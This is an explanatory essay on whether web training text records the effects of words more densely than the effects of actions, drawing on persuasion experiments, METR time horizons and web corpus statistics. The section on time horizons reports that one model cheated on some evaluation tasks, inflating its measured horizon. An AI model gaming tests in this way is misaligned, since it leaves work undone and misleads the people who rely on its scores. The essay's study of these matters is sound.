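# How densely text records the effects of words compared with the effects of actions

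## What does it mean for a text to record a consequence?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from text that people wrote, most of it web pages. Forums, letters and novels contain an enormous number of replies from one person to another, but people who tighten a bolt or delete a file seldom write down what happened next. According to one explanation of how these models developed, they became persuasive before they became reliable at working alone because their training text recorded far more about the effects of words than about the effects of actions. This explanation is hard to test, partly because "recording an effect" could mean several different things.

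### How a model learns from text

In pretraining, one stage of training a language model, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, which is called next-token prediction. Where the model gave the actual next token a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights to raise it. Nobody marks which parts of the text matter, so each token counts equally, whether it comes from a joke, a proof or a bus timetable.

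Post-training is everything that developers do to the weights after pretraining. Some of it is more next-token prediction, on examples of good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a high score. The blog essay *Reflections on Richard Sutton's Interview* (2025) says this score can come from human feedback or from automatic verifiers that check whether an answer is right. Some developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training. *REDSearcher* (2026), which describes a system for long web searches, calls this stage mid-training and justifies it by arguing that pretraining supplies knowledge but no experience of acting in an environment and reading the results.

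### Context, act and effect

A consequence record is a passage that describes a situation, someone's act in it, and the effect of that act. "The fat was smoking, she threw in the wet spinach, and it spat all over the hob" includes all three. "Never put wet spinach in smoking fat" gives the situation and the act but leaves the reader to infer the effect. "There was fat all over the hob" gives only the effect.

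A communicative effect is what a message does to the people who receive it. A physical consequence is a change in material things, like the fat on the hob. An agentic consequence is a change that one step of goal-directed work makes in a task environment, such as a computer or an organisation. For example, a programmer edits a file and the program stops compiling, or a clerk sends an invoice without an order number and the accounts department sends it back. These kinds can overlap. An email to a supplier is both a message and a step in somebody's work, so it can have a communicative effect (the supplier feels pressed) and an agentic one (the delivery date moves).

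The philosopher J. L. Austin supplied the standard vocabulary for communicative effects. In *How To Do Things with Words*, he distinguishes several acts in a man's saying "Shoot her!" The locutionary act is uttering those words with that meaning. The illocutionary act is what the man does *in* saying them, which may be urging, advising or ordering. The perlocutionary act is what he brings about *by* saying them, such as persuading the hearer to shoot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* offers a test for telling the last two apart. A speaker can urge someone just by saying "I hereby urge you to shut the door", but can't persuade someone just by saying "I hereby persuade you", because persuasion requires something to happen in the hearer.

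Austin also points out that orders, questions and offers invite a response, but that the response takes a second act, usually by somebody else. "I ordered him and he obeyed" therefore reports one event and then another, while "I got him to obey" credits the speaker with the obedience. A forum thread has the form of the first sentence. It shows a post and then an answer, and it leaves open how far the post produced the answer. What a reply does show is roughly what Austin called uptake: the other person took in the words and treated them as a question, a warning or whatever they were. (Even that holds only mostly. People reply to posts they have misread all the time.)

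Austin also noticed a different difficulty with physical actions. English has separate verbs for an act of speech and its result, such as *urge* and *persuade* or *argue* and *convince*, but verbs for physical actions tend to include the result. One event may correctly be described as a man moving his trigger finger, pulling the trigger, firing a gun or shooting a donkey. So "she fixed the tap" reports a physical result but not the act that achieved it. Text may well be full of such sentences, from which a reader could learn that taps get fixed but not how.

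Communicative effects also differ in how much they reveal about the hearer, and the differences matter enough to set them out as grades:

- *Reply*: somebody answered.
- *Expressed reaction*: the answer shows anger, amusement or agreement, or says that the writer is convinced.
- *Changed belief*: the hearer now thinks something different.
- *Changed behaviour*: the hearer votes, buys, donates or stops smoking.

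Not every hearer goes through these in order. A reader can change her mind without writing a reply, and many people type "good point" just to get out of a tiresome argument. Only evidence of changed belief or behaviour counts as a persuasion outcome.

A reply to a message is itself text. It enters the corpus as it happens, usually right below the message that prompted it, and no one has to decide to record it. A physical result enters text only if somebody describes it, and writers tend to mention the unusual and skip the obvious. Computer output falls between the two, because a terminal prints its response as text, but on a private screen, and most of that text never reaches the web. Some of it does, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, draws part of its data from public sources such as recordings of terminal sessions.

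A changed belief, like a tightened bolt, is not itself text. It happens in someone's head and enters a corpus only if that person reports it or a researcher asks. Austin remarks in passing that the immediate consequences of saying something are not normally further acts of saying. If that is right, the replies and expressed reactions that accumulate on the web are mostly not what "persuasive" refers to. Anyone who infers skill at persuasion from the abundance of replies therefore has to show how those replies relate to changes in belief.

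### A measure in bits

How much does one record convey? A natural answer is that it conveys something about consequences to the extent that knowing the act makes the effect easier to predict. In bits, that is

$$\log_2 p(\text{effect} \mid \text{context}, \text{act}) - \log_2 p(\text{effect} \mid \text{context})$$

A predictor assigns the effect one probability given both the situation and the act, and another given the situation alone. If learning the act raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the record contributes $\log_2(0.8/0.2) = 2$ bits. The consequence density of a corpus is the sum of these contributions over all its records, divided by its total number of tokens.

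The following three short passages are made up, as are their probabilities and token counts. In the first, two people on a forum discuss buying a flat. One points out that the other has forgotten the service charge, and the effect is the other's concession, "OK, that does change the sums." The second is a line from a bread recipe in which the cook bakes the risen dough for 35 minutes and the crust turns brown. In the third, somebody in a project folder types the command that runs a script, and the machine returns an error naming a missing library.

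| Invented passage | p(effect), context only | p(effect), context and act | Bits | Tokens | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum argument | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 50 | 0.040 |
| Recipe step | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 20 | 0.016 |
| Terminal command | 0.01 | 0.16 | 4.00 | 25 | 0.160 |

The claim concerns the whole corpus, so it can hold even though the terminal session is four times as dense as the forum argument. Suppose a corpus of a million tokens contains 100,000 tokens of forum exchange like this one and 1,000 tokens of terminal session. The forum text contributes 4,000 bits and the terminal text 160, so communicative effects are 25 times as dense across the corpus. Other invented quantities could reverse this result, so somebody would have to count the real ones.

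The measure has real defects, and some of them would bias a comparison between words and actions. The recipe scores low because a reader who sees risen dough and a hot oven already expects a brown crust. A predictor that knew nothing of ovens would supply different numbers, so a corpus has no density in itself, only a density relative to some predictor. A record can also score below zero: if the act made the actual outcome *less* likely, say 0.25 instead of 0.5, it contributes minus one bit, although a surprise of that sort may be just what a learner most needs to see. (Averaged over many cases, with correct probabilities, the total cannot be negative. The average is what information theorists call conditional mutual information.)

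Copying is a more awkward problem for this subject. If "the effect" means the exact wording of a reply rather than a broad class such as "concedes", a reply that repeats the post's words gains many bits from shared vocabulary alone, and forums will look richer in consequences than they are. Conditional probabilities also cannot be used to distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies the effect. Opened umbrellas, for example, predict wet pavements very well but don't cause them. Someone therefore has to judge that the effect resulted from the act before a passage counts as a record, and a whole corpus requires many such judgments.

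Nobody seems to have computed such a figure over a whole pretraining corpus, let alone split it into communicative, physical and agentic parts. There are, however, counts of causal claims. *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* (Hagen, Allein and Potthast, 2026) lists the big collections: 62.7 million relations in CausalNet, 89.1 million in Cause Effect Graph and 11.6 million in CauseNet. These counts are hard to convert into a density because their units are odd. *Guided Generation of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that Cause Effect Graph was built by searching 5.14 terabytes of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for causal sentences and turning them into pairs of single words. "The storm caused a tremendous amount of damage on the landing beaches" yields five pairs, including *storm* with *tremendous* and *storm* with *beach*, even though the sentence describes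 no act and nobody performing one.

Counting whole cause-and-effect phrases comes closer to measuring recorded consequences. *CausalBERT* (2021) describes CausalBank, a collection of 314 million cause-and-effect pairs from English Common Crawl. If these came from the same 5.14 terabytes (both works cite the same 2014 release), that is about one pair per 16 kilobytes, or very roughly one per 4,000 tokens. Hagen and colleagues extracted 198,641 causal claims and counterclaims from 807,335 titles on Reddit's science forum. The titles averaged 13.2 words, so that is about one claim per 54 words. The two rates come from different extraction methods, so the ratio between them means little, but headlines about research findings are very likely far richer in causal claims than the average web page. Even so, most scientific prose does not state causal relations. *PubMedCausal* (2026) used a search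 query about causality to collect 30,000 short pieces of biomedical text, and 86.85% of them contained no causal relation that annotators could mark.

These are all counts of *claims*, typically that one kind of thing leads to another, as in a headline about peanuts in infancy preventing peanut allergy. Hagen and colleagues stress that such a claim is an assertion, not an established effect, and that writers leave out context for brevity. But a general claim can also sum up thousands of particular trials in a dozen words. The formula above scores one passage at a time and would score such a claim no higher than an anecdote, so counting only particular records probably understates what text conveys about the physical world.

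*IQuest-Q1* (2026) does use bits, but to score a model. It reports how many bits per byte the model needs to encode records of competent agents at work that were not in its training data. A lower number means that the model assigns such behaviour a higher probability. The score covers both what agents do and what happens to them, and it does not directly measure how much of either a corpus contains.

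### Does predicting text amount to predicting consequences?

Measuring a corpus in this way is useful only if next-token prediction can teach a model about consequences. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and Turing Award winner, thinks it cannot. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, the transcript of a 2025 podcast interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggests that a program could hardly emulate trillions of tokens of internet text without a world model, meaning some ability to predict what will happen next in the world. Sutton argues that language models can predict what a person would say but "don't have the ability to predict what will happen." He thinks a real model of the world would be a transition model, a belief about what will follow if you do this or that, which you acquire by doing things and watching what happens. This is nearly the triple of context, act and effect,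 with the learner as the actor.

Sutton then denies that models predict even replies. Patel objects that if you ask a model what a user is likely to say next, it will answer. Sutton agrees, but says the model has no prediction "in the substantive sense", because an unexpected reply will not surprise it or change it. Patel asks whether next-token prediction is just that, a guess followed by an update on the surprise. Sutton says it isn't, because the next token is what the model should say rather than how the world will respond.

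Sutton and Patel seem to have different stages in mind. Sutton is right that once a chatbot is in use, a user's odd reply doesn't change its weights. Patel is right about pretraining. When the corpus contains a thread between other people, the tokens of each reply are targets like any others, and training corrects a model that predicts them badly. The same holds for a terminal log, where the tokens after a command are the machine's output. The training objective doesn't favor words over events, so Sutton's objection becomes a question of quantity rather than principle. If pretraining teaches models more about replies than about results, the reason is presumably what the corpus contains, or how predictable each kind of effect is from text.

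Part of the objection still holds, because in pretraining the model never acts and then sees the result. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) concedes that nobody specifically trains language models to model how their actions will affect the world. He regards the dispute over the term "world model" as largely semantic, though, because he cares about whether the pretrained model helps later learning from real results. For training after that stage, he estimates that reinforcement learning that scores only the final outcome yields about one bit per episode. An episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens, so this is less dense than anything in the table above. The error messages and screens returned during an episode contain far more information, but Patel reports hearing from researchers that the most naive way of training on them doesn't work very well.

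Sutton's view has changed little since. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he praises language models as a breakthrough in the use of language, which he estimates is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He also says that the world is massively bigger than everything on the internet. If so, more text would not close the gap between the two.

### The argument in four steps

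The explanation from training text is really a chain of claims, and each of them can fail while the others hold.

1. *Pretraining text holds a dense record of how people react to words.* This is plausible for replies. It could still fail where it counts, if the text rarely shows whose mind changed.
2. *The same text holds only a sparse record of what physical and agentic actions bring about.* Developers who need such records complain of this. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) calls good data on agents' work "extremely scarce", above all for long tasks. Yet the same report finds abundant implicit knowledge of procedures in ordinary text, such as tutorials and worked solutions, and its developers mined that text to build training data. The direct record may be thin and the indirect one good enough.
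3. *A model's skill at producing an effect follows the density of the records of that effect.* This carries most of the weight and has the least obvious support. A model might generalise from a small number of records, or a little of the right data late in training might outweigh an ocean of text early on. Being able to predict an effect is also not the same as being able to bring it about.
4. *Therefore persuasion outran autonomy.* Even with everything before it granted, this needs the two abilities to have arrived in that order, and it needs no other cause to account for the order just as well. A single message can persuade, for instance, while a long task fails if one step in fifty goes wrong.

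This argument depends on only part of Sutton's view. It accepts Sutton's doubt that text teaches models much about the results of actions, but it also depends on Patel's claim that text teaches them to predict replies. If Sutton were right about both, a dense record of replies would teach a model nothing about how people respond, and the persuasiveness of language models would need another explanation.

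## Are language models still better at persuading people than at working alone?

By about 2024, language models could match people at persuasion but not at working alone, which fits the idea that they became persuasive before they became reliable at working alone. Whether the same holds in late 2026 depends a great deal on the kind of work and on which people the model has to match.

### Models against human persuaders

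In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with 150 debates in each condition. Some of the human and GPT-4 opponents received personal information about the person they were debating. The study measured how far people agreed with their opponent afterwards, so it gives evidence that beliefs changed, not just that people replied. GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.7% relative to a human opponent without it, with a confidence interval from 26.3% to 161.4%.

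If 30 people in 100 would have reached some level of agreement after debating a person, an 81.7% rise in the odds makes that about 44 in 100, rather than the 55 that an 81.7% rise in the number of people would give. Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage in the odds fell to 21.3%, which the experiment was too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.31). The same information did not detectably help human debaters.

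Nobody in those debates earned more by winning, so the people may not have tried very hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders according to their results. They recruited 1,242 people online and made 354 of them persuaders. The other 888 took a ten-question quiz on trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers per question, and earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, 354 of them chatted with a human persuader, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 180 worked alone. For each question, the persuader was assigned at random, with equal odds, to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

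Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6). Because of the coin-flip, someone who ignored the chat would give the persuader's answer about 50% of the time, however good or bad they were at quizzes. So the paid humans shifted roughly 10 answers in 100 and Claude roughly 18.

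| Persuader's aim | Followed Claude | Followed a paid human | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |

Claude's advantage over human persuaders was larger when it was misleading people, perhaps because honest persuaders had little room to improve on what quiz takers already knew. Most attempts to mislead still failed. Unlike the humans' influence, Claude's faded over the ten questions, and Liu and colleagues think people complied less once they noticed that Claude was unreliable. They also suggest, based on the wording of the chats, that Claude did better partly because it expressed more conviction.

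Both experiments measured the effect within the same session, so they don't show whether Claude's or GPT-4's advantage over people would last a month. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. This is some evidence that a model's effect can last, but not that it lasts longer than a person's.

These two trials show a larger advantage for models than the literature as a whole. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled studies comparing models with human persuaders and found a negligible average difference of 0.02 standard deviations (p = 0.53). The quiz result is about 0.38 on the same kind of scale. The choice of model, the design of the conversation and the subject together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, though this breakdown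 rests on few studies. Models and humans were therefore about equally persuasive on average, but models did better in some set-ups and worse in others.

Language models matched people at persuasion early. In one study that Liu and colleagues review, people rated vaccine messages written by GPT-3, a 2020 model, above those from a public health authority, though the ratings measured opinions of the messages and not whether they persuaded anyone. In another, text from a language model changed attitudes to smoking and gun control about as much as text written by people did.

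### Time horizons

The longest-running measurements of autonomous competence come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main statistic, the 50% time horizon. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, then lets a model attempt them, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

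Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so the fitted curve predicts that a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

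GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it has an even chance of success on average, was 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR looked at repeated runs on tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore closer to a measure of the share of tasks a model can do reliably than of its chance of success on any one task.

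| Model | METR's result published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | spring 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours |

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. Counting back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the 2024 rate gives an estimated horizon of a little over ten minutes at the start of 2024 and about half an hour that October, when Anthropic released the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that beat the paid persuaders.

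Growth then sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that figure literally, since the confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. But even 5.3 hours is six times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon a year before.

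The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks long enough to test these models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is also hard to measure because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. Since cheating leaves the job undone, the lowest figure is surely the relevant one for anyone who wants to leave an agent to work alone.

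A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Much of the progress in 2024 fell within this easier range and later progress did not, so the recent part of the curve is more impressive than it looks.

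METR built its original tasks to have clear instructions and results that a program can score, and nearly all are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for working alone. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), less than a fifth of its horizon at 50% success.

### Real jobs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how well the company's agents do on the tasks its own researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human intervention finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

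These numbers allow a rough comparison with METR's. If tasks in the two bands typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve of METR's form through the two March figures crosses 50% at about 50 minutes, and one through the October figures crosses it at a little over two hours. By this estimate, OpenAI's agents of October 2026 had about the same horizon on real research as GPT-5 had on METR's tidier tasks in August 2025. Each curve rests on only two points, so the estimate is weak. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed what they hand over, so part of the rise could come from people learning what to delegate.

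Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar comparison at 80% success and found a much larger discrepancy. By Naam's calculation, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The extrapolated horizons are well beyond the lengths METR can measure, so the figure of 33 is unreliable, but the direction of the discrepancy agrees with the other evidence. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program checking it.

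Agents' success rates vary widely even within one company's computer work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. The difference between software and other work therefore doesn't fully explain where models succeed. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", but they ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day.

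METR's latest results show the same weakness in judgment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR had added longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's staff graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are weaker at this kind of work than at coding, but they are improving. A year earlier the best designs were "clearly below the bar", and METR now places those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above" it.

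The best test of language models on ordinary office work is probably in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Six models attempted tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of the six, including the two that lead the group's general capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

The comparison with persuasion is well founded only for work done at a computer. This evidence doesn't cover robots, or agents that have to keep a business going for weeks. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a figure for software is a poor guide to either.

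### Ten listeners in a hundred, ten tasks in a hundred

Much of the discussion about a gap between language models' ability to persuade and their ability to work alone compares success rates that have little to do with each other. A canvasser who changes the minds of ten voters in every hundred is extraordinarily good at the job, but a bookkeeper who gets only ten invoices right in every hundred would soon be fired. If a model changes ten minds in a hundred and finishes ten tasks in a hundred, those equal rates don't show whether it is better at persuasion.

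Persuasion and working alone also differ in what happens after a failure. The canvasser loses a little time on the ninety unmoved voters, but somebody has to check a piece of work to find out that it failed. In an invented example, a task would take a person two hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes her twenty minutes. If the attempt failed, she discards it and does the work herself. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time saves her 12 minutes per task on average, but checking takes 20, so she would do better without it. At OpenAI's 46%, she gains about 35 minutes per task. If checking takes almost no time, as when a computer can verify a mathematical proof, 10% is excellent. The success rate that counts as competent therefore depends on how long checking takes, which varies enormously between kinds of work.

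The baselines also differ. Persuasion experiments measure a model's effect against what people would have thought anyway, or against the effect of a human persuader. An agent's success rate starts from zero, because a task stays undone if no one works on it.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even a single ability has no proper scale. On a proper scale, such as Celsius, one more degree is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but ten more points on a benchmark may be a trivial gain or an enormous one. Scores can usually rank models by ability, but they don't measure how far apart the models are. If Lewis is right, subtracting a model's autonomy from its persuasiveness doesn't give a meaningful number, and we can at most ask whether the model matches people at persuading and at working alone.

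Some of the apparent gap comes from comparing models with amateurs at persuasion and with experts at work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rivals in the quiz were members of the public, recruited online and paid a bonus. The people who set METR's task times are professionals in the relevant field with about five years' experience on average, most of them from leading universities. METR also calculates human times from successful attempts only, so human failures don't count. Most of the quiz persuaders would presumably finish very few of METR's tasks, and by that standard models overtook people at software work years ago. The quiz also included no professional negotiators or fundraisers, who might have beaten Claude comfortably.

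The comparison also involves tasks of different lengths. A persuasive chat takes minutes, and by 2024 models could already do a good share of software tasks that take minutes. A fair counterpart to a two-day programming job would be something like winning over a hostile committee across several meetings. Claude's influence faded over only ten questions, which is slight evidence that models might do poorly at that too.

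### What is left of the gap

The strong version of the claim was fair in 2024. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could match or beat ordinary people at changing minds in a single conversation, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only about an even chance of completing a well-defined software task that took a professional half an hour, and almost no chance at one that took a day. The claim is out of date for the models of late 2026. By early that year, the best models could complete well-specified, automatically checked software tasks that take a professional more than a working day, and they have since become too capable for the tests to measure.

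A narrower gap remains between persuading people and working alone. In one conversation, models are on average as persuasive as ordinary people, and that result comes mostly from models two or more generations old. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that each generation persuades better than the last, so current models are probably more persuasive than ordinary people. Working alone on messy tasks whose quality takes judgment to assess, current models still fall short of a competent employee, and on real research tasks of two to four hours they fail slightly more often than they succeed. The record in training text would have to explain this gap. But the gap is at least as much between short conversations and long, untidy jobs as between words and actions, so any explanation also has to account for why progress on tidy jobs was so much faster.

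## How much training text contains replies and reactions, and does it show who was persuaded?

Roughly one token in twelve of cleaned web text comes from pages that consist mainly of comments or forum posts. The explanation from training text starts from the claim that models are trained on a dense record of how people react to words, and this claim seems sound if "react" means "reply". Text that shows whose mind changed is much rarer, and the people who reply to a message are not representative of the people who read it.

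### Counting pages by format

The best available count comes from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which sorted 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text into 24 formats, such as news articles, tutorials and product pages. Removing junk and duplicates had already shrunk the corpus from 1.64 trillion tokens. The formats in which people talk or react made up 13.5% of the filtered text: comment sections and discussion forums such as Reddit (8.3%), audio transcripts (2.5%), user reviews (1.9%) and question-and-answer forums (0.8%). The formats most likely to explain how things work or how to do them made up 7.7%: tutorials (3.6%), academic writing (2.7%), customer support (0.8%) and documentation (0.6%).

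Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open language model from Meta, labelled pages with a format from the list, based on each page's address and up to 50,000 characters of its text. Running it over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Wettig and colleagues trained a classifier of 140 million parameters to reproduce its labels, first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one. The classifier agreed with the large model 91.8% of the time, but that figure covers only the 79% of pages where the large model was at least 75% confident. Errors matter most for small formats. If the classifier mislabelled one blog in a hundred as a question-and-answer forum, those blogs would account for more than a quarter of that format's share.

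Each page also got only one label, for its most prominent format. A news report with forty comments counts as a news article, so the 8.3% leaves out most of the arguing below articles. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset of 24 trillion tokens, uses the same list of formats but allows a second label when a page fits two, so it could be used to count articles with substantial comment threads.

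A format's share of training text is only a rough measure of how densely that text records consequences. Audio transcripts include lectures and speeches, in which nobody replies. User reviews are reactions to things like toasters and hotels, so they often report physical consequences ("the handle came off in a week"). Question-and-answer forums are full of replies, but a reply like "tried that, now it won't boot" records what an action did to a computer. Novels, which Wettig and colleagues count as creative writing (1.9%), contain plenty of persuasion, but it is invented.

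Even if conversational formats recorded only the effects of words and instructional formats only the effects of actions, their shares of the corpus wouldn't show which kind of effect it records more densely. The conversational formats hold 1.75 times as many tokens as the instructional ones, so the two would record equal amounts if each instructional token carried 1.75 times as much information about consequences. Nobody has measured whether it does. Much forum text consists of replies like "thanks for sharing!", which are so predictable that they convey almost nothing.

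Personal blogs are a bigger uncertainty because they are the largest format, at 22.9%. A single post may cover an argument with a sister-in-law, a loaf that didn't rise and trouble with a printer. If a quarter of blog text described what the writer did to objects or machines and what happened as a result, that would add 5.7 points to the instructional formats' 7.7 and make the two sides almost exactly equal. This calculation doesn't count any blog text about arguments between people.

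### Filters can reverse the balance

After this first cleaning, developers usually score the remaining pages for quality and keep the best, but they define quality differently. The FineWeb-Edu filter is a small model that predicts how educational a larger model would rate a page. The filter for DCLM, another large open corpus, selects pages that resemble a set of reference texts. Wettig and colleagues describe those texts as mostly conversations with GPT-4, and *Essential-Web v1.0* adds that they include posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

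Wettig and colleagues applied both filters to their corpus, keeping about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens each time.

| Share of tokens | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| All four conversational formats | 13.5% | 7.5% | 21.3% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| All four instructional formats | 7.7% | 18.6% | 11.9% |
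| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |

With the FineWeb-Edu filter, instructional text outweighs conversation by about two and a half to one. The DCLM filter raises both groups' shares of the text by about half, so the ratio between them barely changes. Its reference texts include Reddit posts, which probably explains why it favors comment sections. It still discards most comment text, as it does most text overall. About 3.7 billion of the 16.6 billion comment tokens remain, compared with 1.3 billion under FineWeb-Edu.

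The share of training text that consists of replies varies, and choosing the mix to suit a particular test could change it further. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The predicted mixture included 20.2% tutorials and only 4.8% comment sections.

Differences this large make it possible to test whether the density of replies in training text makes models persuasive. If it does, a model trained on text filtered with DCLM's method should persuade better than an otherwise identical model trained on text filtered with FineWeb-Edu's. The differences also make it risky to apply any of these shares to a commercial model. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training text for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models that matched or beat people in the persuasion trials.

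### Do comments survive the conversion to text?

Comments can be lost even earlier, when a program called an extractor turns a page's code into plain text and removes menus, adverts and footers. The big open corpora use different extractors: DCLM uses Resiliparse, FineWeb-Edu uses Trafilatura and Nemotron-CC uses jusText (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond a Single Extractor*).

Trafilatura's documentation page *With Python* says that the program includes comment sections at the bottom of articles by default, and that a developer can exclude them with one setting. Resiliparse's reference page *HTML2Text* describes an option to treat comment sections as main content. The Resiliparse user guide says the program removes navigation, sidebars, footers, some adverts and invisible elements when it looks for main content, but does not list comments among the elements removed.

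Developers seem to have chosen between these tools for other reasons. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) justifies using Trafilatura by saying that it retained less boilerplate and menu text than the alternatives. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM corpus, reports that Resiliparse keeps about 10% more text than Trafilatura and runs roughly eight times as fast.

At least one text extractor, Resiliparse, keeps most comments when it converts web pages to plain text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) replaced the comments on saved web pages with test text and ran Resiliparse on the pages. The plain text included 71.9% of the test comments.

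Trafilatura keeps comments by default, but it extracts forum threads much less accurately than articles. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) compared the output of 13 extractors with a careful record of each page's main content. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of the right words that the extractor kept with the share of kept words that were right, and reaches 1 for a perfect match. Trafilatura scored 0.924 on articles but 0.575 on 113 forum pages, while Resiliparse fell from 0.871 to 0.758. Foley attributes the low forum scores to extractors treating anything marked as a comment in the page's code as clutter. This does little harm to a news article, but comments are the main content of a forum thread. A corpus built with Trafilatura may therefore contain the comments under an article about vaccines but lose much of a forum thread on the same subject.

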